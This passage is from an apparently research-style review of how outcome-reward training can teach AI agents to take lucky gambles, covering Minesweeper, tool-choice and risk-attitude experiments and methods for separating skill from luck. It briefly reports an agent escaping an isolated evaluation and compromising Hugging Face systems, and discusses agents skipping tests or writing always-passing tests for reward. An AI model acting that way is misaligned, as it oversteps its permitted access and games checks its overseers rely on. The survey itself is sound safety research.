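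The first row is the most relevant to gambling. Choosing the hammer after one failure is a bad bet, but it wins about one time in five, and each win earns the full reward. Training still cut the hammer's share of choices by more than half. Choices improved in all six combinations of training objective and group size. Training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

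This is good evidence that outcome rewards can reduce bad gambles when failures count and the model often tries the better action. Training failed when the better action was too rare. The experiment can't show whether training makes models prefer variance, because its rewards are pass-or-fail. It also tested the models only on new problems in the same game, not on other kinds of risk. The largest models had 85 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

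Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Its later versions switched tools more readily after a failure, but the model couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the training experiment.

### Minesweeper when only winning counts

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a larger language model, with 4 billion parameters, playing Minesweeper. The player uncovers cells on a grid, and each safe cell shows how many of its neighbors hide mines. Uncovering a mine ends the game, so mistakes are irreversible. The researchers trained the model on puzzles that take eight turns, then tested it on 500 new puzzles with a 12-turn limit.

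In one version of the training, the model earned a reward only if it cleared the board. In the others, it earned part of the reward if it left the board unfinished without hitting a mine.

| Reward for an unfinished board | Cleared | Hit a mine | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

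The model trained only on success hit mines much more often in the second half of the game. Arora and colleagues explain this as gambling, because when success becomes unlikely, a safe move that leaves the board unfinished earns no reward, while a risky move could still win.

Suppose that on the last turn the model can clear the board only by guessing, and the guess is safe with probability *p*. An exploded mine and an unfinished board both score 0, so the guess is worth *p*, a safe move is worth 0, and guessing is best even if *p* is tiny. Training can therefore encourage risky guesses even if it counts every failure. This fits the version of the worry in which the reward ignores the harm from a failed gamble, though here the harm is visible. If an unfinished board earned 0.5 instead, guessing would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 0.5.

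The models may have hit some of the mines through poor play rather than a readiness to gamble, but skill can't easily explain the whole difference between them. Late boards are harder because the easy cells are gone, and the model trained with a reward of 0.5 also cleared more boards. Yet among the games that each model failed to clear, the success-only model hit a mine in 52% and the 0.5 model in 27%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led the 0.5 model to boards that were easier to finish.

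A follow-up could separate gambles from mistakes by using the visible numbers to calculate the odds that each cell hides a mine. It could also run the original model on the same boards, because the table only compares models trained with different rewards and can't show whether success-only training made the model gamble more than it did before training.

The training method may also have contributed. The success-only version used MaxRL, which, like rejection sampling, maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. This objective can favor long shots, as in the earlier example with nearly hopeless tasks.

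The same incentive appeared in mathematics. One model trained only for correct answers wrote, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." Arora and colleagues trained another model with different rewards for answering "I don't know" and used the prompt to tell it how cautious to be. On competition problems, the model answered wrongly 8.9% of the time at its most cautious setting and 79.1% at its boldest, but its success rate was only 3.1 points lower at the cautious setting. The boldest prompt told the model always to attempt an answer, so the difference reflects instructions as well as rewards.

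Too large a reward for caution can make a model stop attempting the task. A mathematics model trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining ended up abstaining on every training problem. In a maze task, any reward of 0.3 or more for retreating to a safe square soon led the policy to do nothing else. With a reward of 0.3, a model that currently succeeds less than 30% of the time earns more on average by retreating, so it stops practicing the harder task. This resembles the hot stove effect, although here the model may have judged its current odds correctly.

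To prevent this, Arora and colleagues maximize

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where *c* is the reward for the safe option, *p<sub>S</sub>* is the chance of success and *p<sub>E</sub>* is the chance of an error. Suppose a simple softmax policy abstains 98% of the time and otherwise succeeds or errs with equal chance. If *c* is 0.4, the average push toward success is 0.006 under the ordinary objective and 0.594 under this one, so the policy can still learn to try again.

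### Risk attitudes in released models

Other researchers have measured models' attitudes to risk directly with questionnaires and lotteries. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The table shows the scores of three related models under a plain prompt, a prompt that encouraged risk and a prompt that encouraged caution.

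| Model | Plain | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before later training | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 |

Under the plain prompt, all six models scored in the "average" range, and the two models in the table that had later training scored slightly lower than the original. These results show no sign that later training made models readier to gamble. They are weak evidence about outcome rewards, though, because developers trained the Instruct model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, and the DeepSeek model to copy solutions from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning.

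The prompts changed the scores far more than the training did. The Instruct model's score differed by more than 27 points between the bold and cautious prompts, while the highest and lowest scores in the plain column differed by about 3 points. A before-and-after test would therefore have to use the same wording both times, and preferably repeat the comparison with several wordings.

Describing a model as having a single risk attitude may also be misleading. Wang and colleagues asked each model to choose between pairs of lotteries, then looked for the *utility function* (a rule that assigns a value to each amount of money) that best predicted its choices. The best function predicted 94% of the Instruct model's choices, 70% of the original Llama model's and only 60% of the DeepSeek model's, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If a model's choices fit no stable rule, an increase in risky choices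 after training could mean that it has become more erratic rather than fonder of risk.

### Whether the habit would spread

A habit of gambling would matter more if it carried over to tasks outside training. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does by training models to choose particular lotteries. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one.

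For the most risk-seeking version, the preferred answers were chosen with a utility function that, in its usual form, is proportional to the sixth power of the amount. Under that function, a lottery that pays $100 or $200 with equal chance averages $150 but is worth about as much as a guaranteed $179. The trained models usually followed their target on new lotteries, including ones with four options instead of two.

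On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, the risk-seeking version gave the boldest financial answers and judged risks as less serious, but versions trained with different attitudes to risk differed much less on ethical, social, recreational and health questions. This suggests that narrow training mostly changes behavior in similar situations. However, the models learned from examples of the choices they should make, whereas outcome-based training would have to produce a risk preference through wins and losses. Questionnaire answers may also differ from what a model does when it can act.

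In at least one experiment, caution learned in mathematics may have spread to other subjects. Arora and colleagues trained a model to abstain on mathematics problems, then gave it unanswerable questions in history, medicine and other fields. A more cautious prompt raised its score for abstaining at the right times from 0.47 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. A model without this training might also have responded to the prompt, so the result is only suggestive evidence that the habit carried over.

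The puzzle models give a clearer example, though within one game. In one run, the model never tried the hammer for one of the nine rules during training, but its probability of switching tools for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try the other tool after a failure, whatever the tools were. If skipping tests worked in the same way, an agent could learn to skip them on one kind of software and then do the same on another.

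A habit can also spread because it tends to occur alongside something that earns reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be 1 if an attempt contains a gamble and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Since ω averages 1 over the old policy's attempts, the change in the share of gambles is

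$$\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The covariance is positive if the update tends to favor attempts that contain gambles, whether or not the gambles helped them succeed. In the first round of the earlier filtered-imitation example, the covariance is −0.14, which matches the fall in gambling from 50% to 36%.

An invented example shows how a bad gamble could gain from this. Half of a coding agent's attempts are fast and half are slow, and fast attempts succeed more often because the tasks have a time limit. The agent skips its tests in 80% of fast attempts and 20% of slow ones. Skipping them lowers the success rate from 80% to 75% in fast attempts and from 60% to 55% in slow ones.

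Attempts that skip tests still succeed more often, 71% of the time against 64%, because most of them are fast. Repeated rounds of filtered imitation would raise the share of attempts that skip tests from 50% to about 64% after nine rounds. By then almost all attempts would be fast, and training would begin to favor the fast attempts that include tests. After 50 rounds, about 14% of attempts would skip tests. Developers who stopped early would have a more reckless agent than they started with, even though training counted failures fairly throughout. The rise could last longer if the agent struggled to learn to be fast without also skipping tests.

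Soubki and colleagues found the same kind of effect in a simulated policy. Under GRPO, traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones, although the traits themselves didn't affect the reward. They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints of varying accuracy, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how often the model followed wrong hints.

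The experiment didn't measure attitudes to risk, although following an unreliable hint is a little like gambling. Researchers calculate the equation's ω by comparing the model before and after an update, so it measures a change that has already happened. Predicting how gambling would spread would require knowing how an update on one task alters the model's behavior on others.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to obtain reward, since that strategy works in many tasks. A model that reasoned this way would gamble on the last turn of a Minesweeper game that rewards only success, but would play safe if an unfinished board earned enough reward. More varied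 training could therefore make reward-seeking more common without giving models a general preference for risk.

### Lessons written from chance outcomes

Luck can also affect a model's later decisions without any training. Some agents write themselves notes after each task and read them before the next. *Lessons from Luck* tested 11 models in 256 invented work settings, each offering a choice of two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

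Each model read about a previous run that had used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed by chance, then wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model received the lesson, the result of that run and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. The table shows how often it chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
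| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The models chose the worse tool much more often after the better one failed by chance, but a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. Bad luck put the models off the sound choice, as in the hot stove effect, whereas the original worry is that lucky wins make gambles more attractive. An agent that learned this way might stop running tests after a careful deployment failed, even if it had never skipped them and succeeded.

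The effect is smaller across all runs, because the better tool rarely fails. If it fails 15% of the time, about 1.8% of the runs that follow its use would start with the worse tool.

Some of the asymmetry may come from how the researchers asked for lessons. They asked the model to record what had worked after a success and to write recovery procedures after a failure, and the second request invites a recommendation to change something. When they used the same instructions for both outcomes and allowed the model to recommend no change, the rate after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Three of the lessons that misled later sessions were advice to switch tools after an error during a run, which those sessions applied to their first choice in a new run.

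The record also kept lucky successes from misleading the models, because it plainly showed that the worse tool was less reliable. An agent without such a record might learn more from a lucky win. The wording of the record affected the results after failures. The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 points when the record stated that failures were independent, and by 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed may be reasonable, since the failure could be a sign of a continuing fault.

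After a chance failure, with the lesson in memory, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The experiment doesn't show whether training caused these differences. It also can't show how outcome rewards would change a model's weights, because each lesson came from a single run, while training averages over many runs.

### The 2026 incidents as evidence

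Agents have taken serious unauthorized actions outside such experiments, but these incidents are weak evidence about whether rewarded gambles caused them. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, exploited an unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had loosened some of its models' usual restrictions to see what they could do, which may have contributed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. That motive is an inference, and it doesn't explain how the agents came to accept the risk. As with the deletion of PocketOS's database, connecting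 the behavior to rewards for lucky gambles would require evidence from training, such as records of similar gambles that succeeded and an earlier version of the model that took fewer risks in the same situation.

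## Methods for separating skill from luck

Return decomposition, shared random faults, reruns from a decision and baselines that account for luck mainly make each update less noisy without changing its average direction. Rewards for particular steps and objectives that penalize very bad outcomes do change the average direction, and therefore what the policy learns.

Reducing noise can't fix a reward that favors a gamble. In the earlier bookings example, skipping the tests sometimes corrupts data but succeeds more often than testing (92% against 90%), so a pass-or-fail reward favors it. It takes about 1,600 attempts of each kind for that gap to be twice its standard error. A method that halved the variance would need about 800, so the agent could learn the harmful habit sooner.

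### Baselines that know about later events

An ordinary baseline uses only information from before the decision. Mesnard and colleagues propose one that also uses some later events. In their football example, Alice doesn't know beforehand that her teammate Megan is a strong player, so an ordinary baseline puts their team's chance of winning at 50%. A baseline that also uses how well Megan played would predict a win, so Alice's mistakes would get almost no credit for it.

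The later information must not reveal what the agent did. Suppose a coding agent tests its fix half the time. In 20% of attempts, the hosting provider has an outage and every deployment fails. Without an outage, tested deployments succeed 90% of the time and otherwise time out harmlessly, while untested ones succeed 70% of the time and otherwise crash the service. The table compares four baselines, each predicting the average reward given the information it uses.

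| What the baseline knows | Average advantage of testing | Average advantage of skipping tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the decision | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Whether the provider had an outage | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Whether the service went down for any reason | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Whether the agent tested | 0 | 0 |

Accounting for outages in the baseline leaves the averages unchanged and cuts the variance of the advantages by 44%, because the agent is no longer penalized for outages. The third baseline treats every crash as bad luck, including crashes caused by untested fixes. This removes the penalty when the gamble fails but still penalizes careful attempts that run out of time, so training favors skipping tests. The faulty correction for luck therefore makes premise 4 true. The fourth baseline subtracts the chosen action's average reward, so the agent learns nothing.

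Developers can pick suitable information by hand, such as the provider's outage records. The main method of Mesnard and colleagues learns this information instead. One network summarizes the whole trajectory, and a second tries to predict the agent's action from that summary. The first network is trained to produce summaries that help predict the outcome but not the action. If the summary is independent of the action in each situation, the average update is correct and the advantages vary no more than with an ordinary baseline.

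One test of the new method used a task in which an agent could pick up a key, collect apples, and then use the key to open a door for 1 point. Each apple was worth 1 or 10 points, set at random for the episode, and this variation largely hid the value of the key. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, and the new method reached that level much faster. In a simpler task with very little noise, the new method's performance dropped because its summary leaked some information about the action, which led the method to credit part of the agent's success to chance.

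### Estimating luck directly

Pan and Schölkopf, who split a trajectory's reward into the policy's average, skill and luck, also show how to estimate each part. They treat the environment as a second player, "nature", that chooses what happens after each action. The luck in a step is then nature's advantage,

$$B(s,a,s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

where *V* gives a situation's value and *s*′ is the situation that followed.

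Their method estimates the three parts jointly so that they add up to the observed rewards. The skill term must average zero over the policy's actions in each situation, and the luck term must average zero over the possible results of each action. Without the second condition, the luck term could absorb the effect of the agent's choices.

That condition is hard to impose because it involves the probability of every possible next situation. Pan and Schölkopf approximate it with a network that sorts results into a limited number of types. Errors in this network could cause some effects of luck to be counted as skill, or the reverse.

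The method can learn from another policy's attempts without data on how that policy chose its actions, which makes old logs more useful. But it can identify the three parts uniquely only if every possible result has some chance of appearing in the data. If every untested deployment in a log happened to work, splitting up the rewards wouldn't reveal that such deployments can fail.

### A task with a skill branch and a luck branch

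*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a 100-step task to test whether methods can tell skill from luck. The first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the final action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip at the second step determines the reward, regardless of the agent's later actions. An agent that acts at random averages about 0.5 on either branch, so the skill branch becomes better only as the agent learns the right final action.

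One method replays a trajectory with some of its actions replaced. It reuses the recorded random events wherever the replay reaches the same situation and takes the same action, and samples new ones elsewhere. An action's credit is its *Shapley value*, which is the change in outcome from replacing that action, averaged over different choices of which other actions are also replaced.

Li and colleagues compared how different methods assign credit. Only their method gave the first action more credit after a skilful win than after a lucky one. On the luck branch, where the final action has no effect, only their method and the ordinary advantage gave that action no credit.

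The learning results depended on noise. Without added noise, several existing methods learned the task at least as reliably as the new one. Hindsight credit assignment failed because it evaluates an action by how likely it looks given the final situation, and both branches end in the same situation.

The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, the noise in the total reward has a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the best possible play on one branch earns only about 0.5 more than on the other. REINFORCE failed, as did PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The other existing methods, including the one by Mesnard and colleagues, also got worse, and the new method succeeded most often. Li and colleagues had predicted that methods unable to assign credit across 100 steps would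 settle on the luck branch, where the reward comes early.

The new method has the same average update as ordinary policy gradient, so it reduces noise without changing the goal. It needs a simulator that developers can reset, and the experiments used only small artificial problems.

### Giving every attempt the same faults

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but one attempt may score higher only because it encountered fewer random faults. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tested a remedy called *pairing*, which gives all attempts in a group the same random faults. Each fault depends on which tool the agent calls, on which record, and how many times it has already made that call. Two attempts that match on all three get the same fault, even if their earlier steps differed.

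Sakib measures the possible benefit with the *luck share*, the fraction of the variance in rewards that comes from the environment:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}.$$

Here σ²<sub>env</sub> is the variance of the policy's average reward across sets of faults, and σ²<sub>pol</sub> is the remaining variance. The remainder includes how well the policy copes with particular faults, so it isn't purely skill. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards by the fraction λ.

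The experiments trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, with eight attempts per group. In one condition, a quarter of eligible tool calls had a fault, such as an error, an outage or out-of-date data. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 at the start and 0.44 to 0.53 after 100 training steps. These figures don't show how much luck affects agents in general, because Sakib chose the faults to make luck matter, and an earlier version of the environment had a luck share of only 0.03.

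In the other condition, the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts. When these errors were independent, 55.8% of the groups in which every attempt was correct still had unequal rewards. When the errors were shared, none did. If the grader fails one of eight correct attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 each, although all eight deserve the same score.

| | Paired | Independent |
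|---|---|---|
| Final success, trained with tool faults | 66.8% | 61.8% |
| Final success, trained with grader errors | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The evidence that pairing speeds up learning is weak. Sakib's main test, registered before most of the runs, required pairing to raise average success during training by at least 3 points and to help in every pair of runs. Pairing failed this test under both tool faults and grader errors. Under tool faults the average gain was 3.7 points, but one pair showed a loss of 0.2. Under grader errors the gain was 0.3 points. Pairing did improve final success under tool faults in all three pairs of training runs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points.

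One possible reason is that shared faults can make a whole group succeed or fail together. Under tool faults, just over half of the paired groups had identical rewards and so produced no update, compared with about 13% of the independent groups.

Pairing can even make updates noisier. In Sakib's example, one of two equally likely actions always succeeds and the other always fails. The grader again marks 10% of successes as failures, and each group has eight attempts. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but raises the variance of the update from 0.0026 to 0.0058. This variance rises because a shared error cancels the whole group's update, while independent errors usually leave enough correct scores to show which action is better.

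For grader errors of this kind, and without GRPO's division by the spread, pairing reduces the variance of the update exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 < \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{i\in C}\|S_i-\bar S\|^2\big]}{G^2}.$$

Here *g* is the group's update without grader errors, *G* is the group size, and *C* is the set of truly correct attempts. *S<sub>i</sub>* is the direction that makes attempt *i* more likely, and *S̄* is the average of these directions. Pairing therefore helps when correct attempts would push the model in varied directions that largely cancel. In the example, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014. For the language model, the left side was only about a fifth to a quarter of the right. Pairing cut that model's variance by 21% to 30% under grader errors and by 40% to 63% under tool faults.

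Sakib's proof that pairing preserves the direction of the average update applies only when advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation. With that division, shared luck can favor a bad gamble even when rewards are pass or fail. Suppose half of a large group takes a safe action, which succeeds 90% of the time independently in each attempt. The other half takes a gamble whose attempts all succeed together 85% of the time and otherwise all fail. The gamble's average advantage is −0.025 without the division and +0.06 with it. Sakib's training runs used the division but didn't measure risk-taking, so they don't show whether this happened.

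### Rerunning from a decision

Developers can estimate a decision's value by returning to the point where it was made and letting the policy continue from there many times. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for mathematics problems, where a rerun only requires feeding the unfinished solution back to the model. It ran nine continuations from each point in a solution. The credit for a step was the average success of continuations started just after it minus the average success of those started just before it.

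Nine reruns give a rough estimate for any one decision. In the deployment example, the gap between testing (95%) and skipping the tests (70%) is only about 1.5 times its standard error with nine reruns after each choice. The errors average out over many decisions, so the training update is still correct on average.

The extra reruns made each round of training take up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But the models needed fewer rounds, so the larger one reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about one-third. For most of training, PPO's value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

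Much of the remaining noise comes from the model's later choices, which count as luck when developers judge an earlier decision. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed set of documents. Its method, TWICE, changes one decision and then, for the later steps, reuses the random numbers the model originally used to choose each token.

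If a decision doesn't matter and the agent succeeds half the time, two independent continuations will end differently half the time by chance. If they share random numbers, they usually end the same way, so the decision correctly gets no credit. Surio and colleagues estimated the true value of 1,036 decisions with 128 reruns each, then checked how often each method gave credit with the wrong sign to decisions that mattered.

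| Method | Wrong sign | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% | 1.0 |
| One independent rerun of selected decisions | 21.7% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO, two reruns per point | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 6.9% | 1.7 |

A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 42.7% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks with TWICE, 40.3% with independent reruns and 37.4% with GRPO. Doubling the number of GRPO attempts raised accuracy only to 38.1%, so generating more text doesn't alone explain TWICE's gain over GRPO.

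Reruns require an environment that developers can restore, which is possible with a copied test server but not after an email has gone to a customer. To get its full benefit, TWICE also needs tools that give the same results when replayed, or stored copies of those results. Its advantage shrinks over long continuations, and the experiments allowed at most eight searches. Neither kind of rerun is likely to reveal a disaster that happens once in 100,000 attempts.

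### Scoring the process

Instead of rerunning the agent, developers can train a network to predict success from each point in an attempt and score each action by how much the prediction changes. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, do this with a method called SCALE. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted chance of success before step *t*, the credit for that step is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} \lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}),$$

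where the last prediction is the actual result, 1 or 0. This λ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the luck share. At 0, only the immediate change counts. At 1, the changes add up to the final result minus the earlier prediction, so all the later luck returns.

In the deployment example, with λ at 0 and perfect predictions, testing gets +0.125 and skipping the tests gets −0.125, whether or not the deployment works. These are the skill values calculated earlier, so the method only reduces noise.

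If the predictions are wrong, the method can change what the agent learns. If a network predicts that untested deployments work 97% of the time when the true rate is 70%, skipping tests gets a credit of +0.145, more than testing gets. Liu and colleagues found that PPO's usual reward predictor ranked actions almost at random when the actions were far from the end of a task. SCALE therefore combines its new credit with the ordinary advantage and gives the new credit less weight when the success predictions are poor. However, this weight depends on overall accuracy, so it could fail to reflect errors about an action the agent rarely takes. SCALE improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the comparison methods.

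Developers can also reward good practice directly. In the bookings example, a bonus of 0.05 for running tests raises the tested route's average reward to 0.95, above the untested route's 0.92. But an agent could write a test that always passes, collect the bonus and deploy the unchecked fix, earning an average reward of 0.97. A large bonus could also teach the agent to run a two-hour test suite after correcting a spelling mistake.

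A second language model can judge whether the tests were meaningful. Zhang notes that using language models as judges has no direct equivalent in older reinforcement learning. However, the judge's mistakes become part of the reward. In the image-question experiments by Jia and colleagues, described earlier, adding a score for each step produced slightly fewer correct, consistent answers than outcome rewards alone.

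### Penalizing very bad outcomes

A *tail-averse* objective gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A common one is *conditional value at risk*, the average reward over a fixed percentage of attempts with the lowest rewards. In the bookings example, if each corruption scores −10, the worst 10% of untested deployments average −7.8 and the worst 10% of tested ones average 0, so the objective favors testing.

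A tail-averse objective can't penalize damage that the reward leaves out. If corruption scores 0 like any other failure, the worst 10% of untested deployments have an average score of 0.2, because they include a few successes. The objective then favors skipping tests, as ordinary training does.

With graded scores, a risk-averse objective can remove a preference for variance. The risk-sensitive formula from the discussion of exploration, (1/β) log 𝔼[*e*<sup>β*r*</sup>], becomes risk-averse when β is negative. If β is −4, a program certain to pass 60% of its tests has a value of 0.6. A program with a 60% chance of passing every test and a 40% chance of passing none has a value of 0.22, although both programs have an average score of 0.6.

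Scoring a policy only on its worst outcomes can also stop learning. If rewards are pass-or-fail and the policy fails at least 10% of the time, its worst 10% of attempts all score 0, so raising its success rate from 50% to 80% doesn't improve that score. When training covers many tasks, the worst attempts may come mostly from hard tasks rather than from gambles.

Tail aversion can also make an agent reject a good gamble. Suppose a careful action always earns 0.9, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 99.9% and otherwise causes a disaster that scores −10. The gamble averages 0.989, but its worst 1% of outcomes average −0.1, so an objective based on the worst 1% chooses the careful action. If −10 is the right score for the disaster, this choice lowers the average reward by 0.089 per attempt. But if developers have underestimated the damage and the disaster should score below −99, the careful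 action is better on average. Tail aversion can therefore protect against penalizing a disaster too lightly, provided the disaster appears in training.

### Matching the method to the cause

The right method depends on why training favors the gamble.

| Cause | Suitable methods |
|---|---|
| Early luck or too few attempts | Luck-aware baselines, reruns and sometimes shared faults; double estimators for value-based methods |
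| Training copies only winning attempts, or requests a high return from a fixed log | Using the failures, or labeling attempts with average returns, as ESPER does |
| GRPO's division shrinks large or shared losses | Removing the division |
| The damage appears after scoring | Delaying the score, much like deferred pay |
| The reward omits or caps the damage | Counting its full cost, or rewarding reliable precautions |
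| Disasters are too rare to appear in training | Simulating them and including their cost |
| The average reward favors a risk that developers want to avoid | A tail-averse objective |

To help identify why training favors a gamble, developers can rerun both the gamble and the careful action many times from the same point, recording the actual harm as well as the reward. If the gamble gets less reward on average, the likely causes are the update rule, the selection of attempts or early luck. If it gets more reward but does more harm, the reward needs to change.
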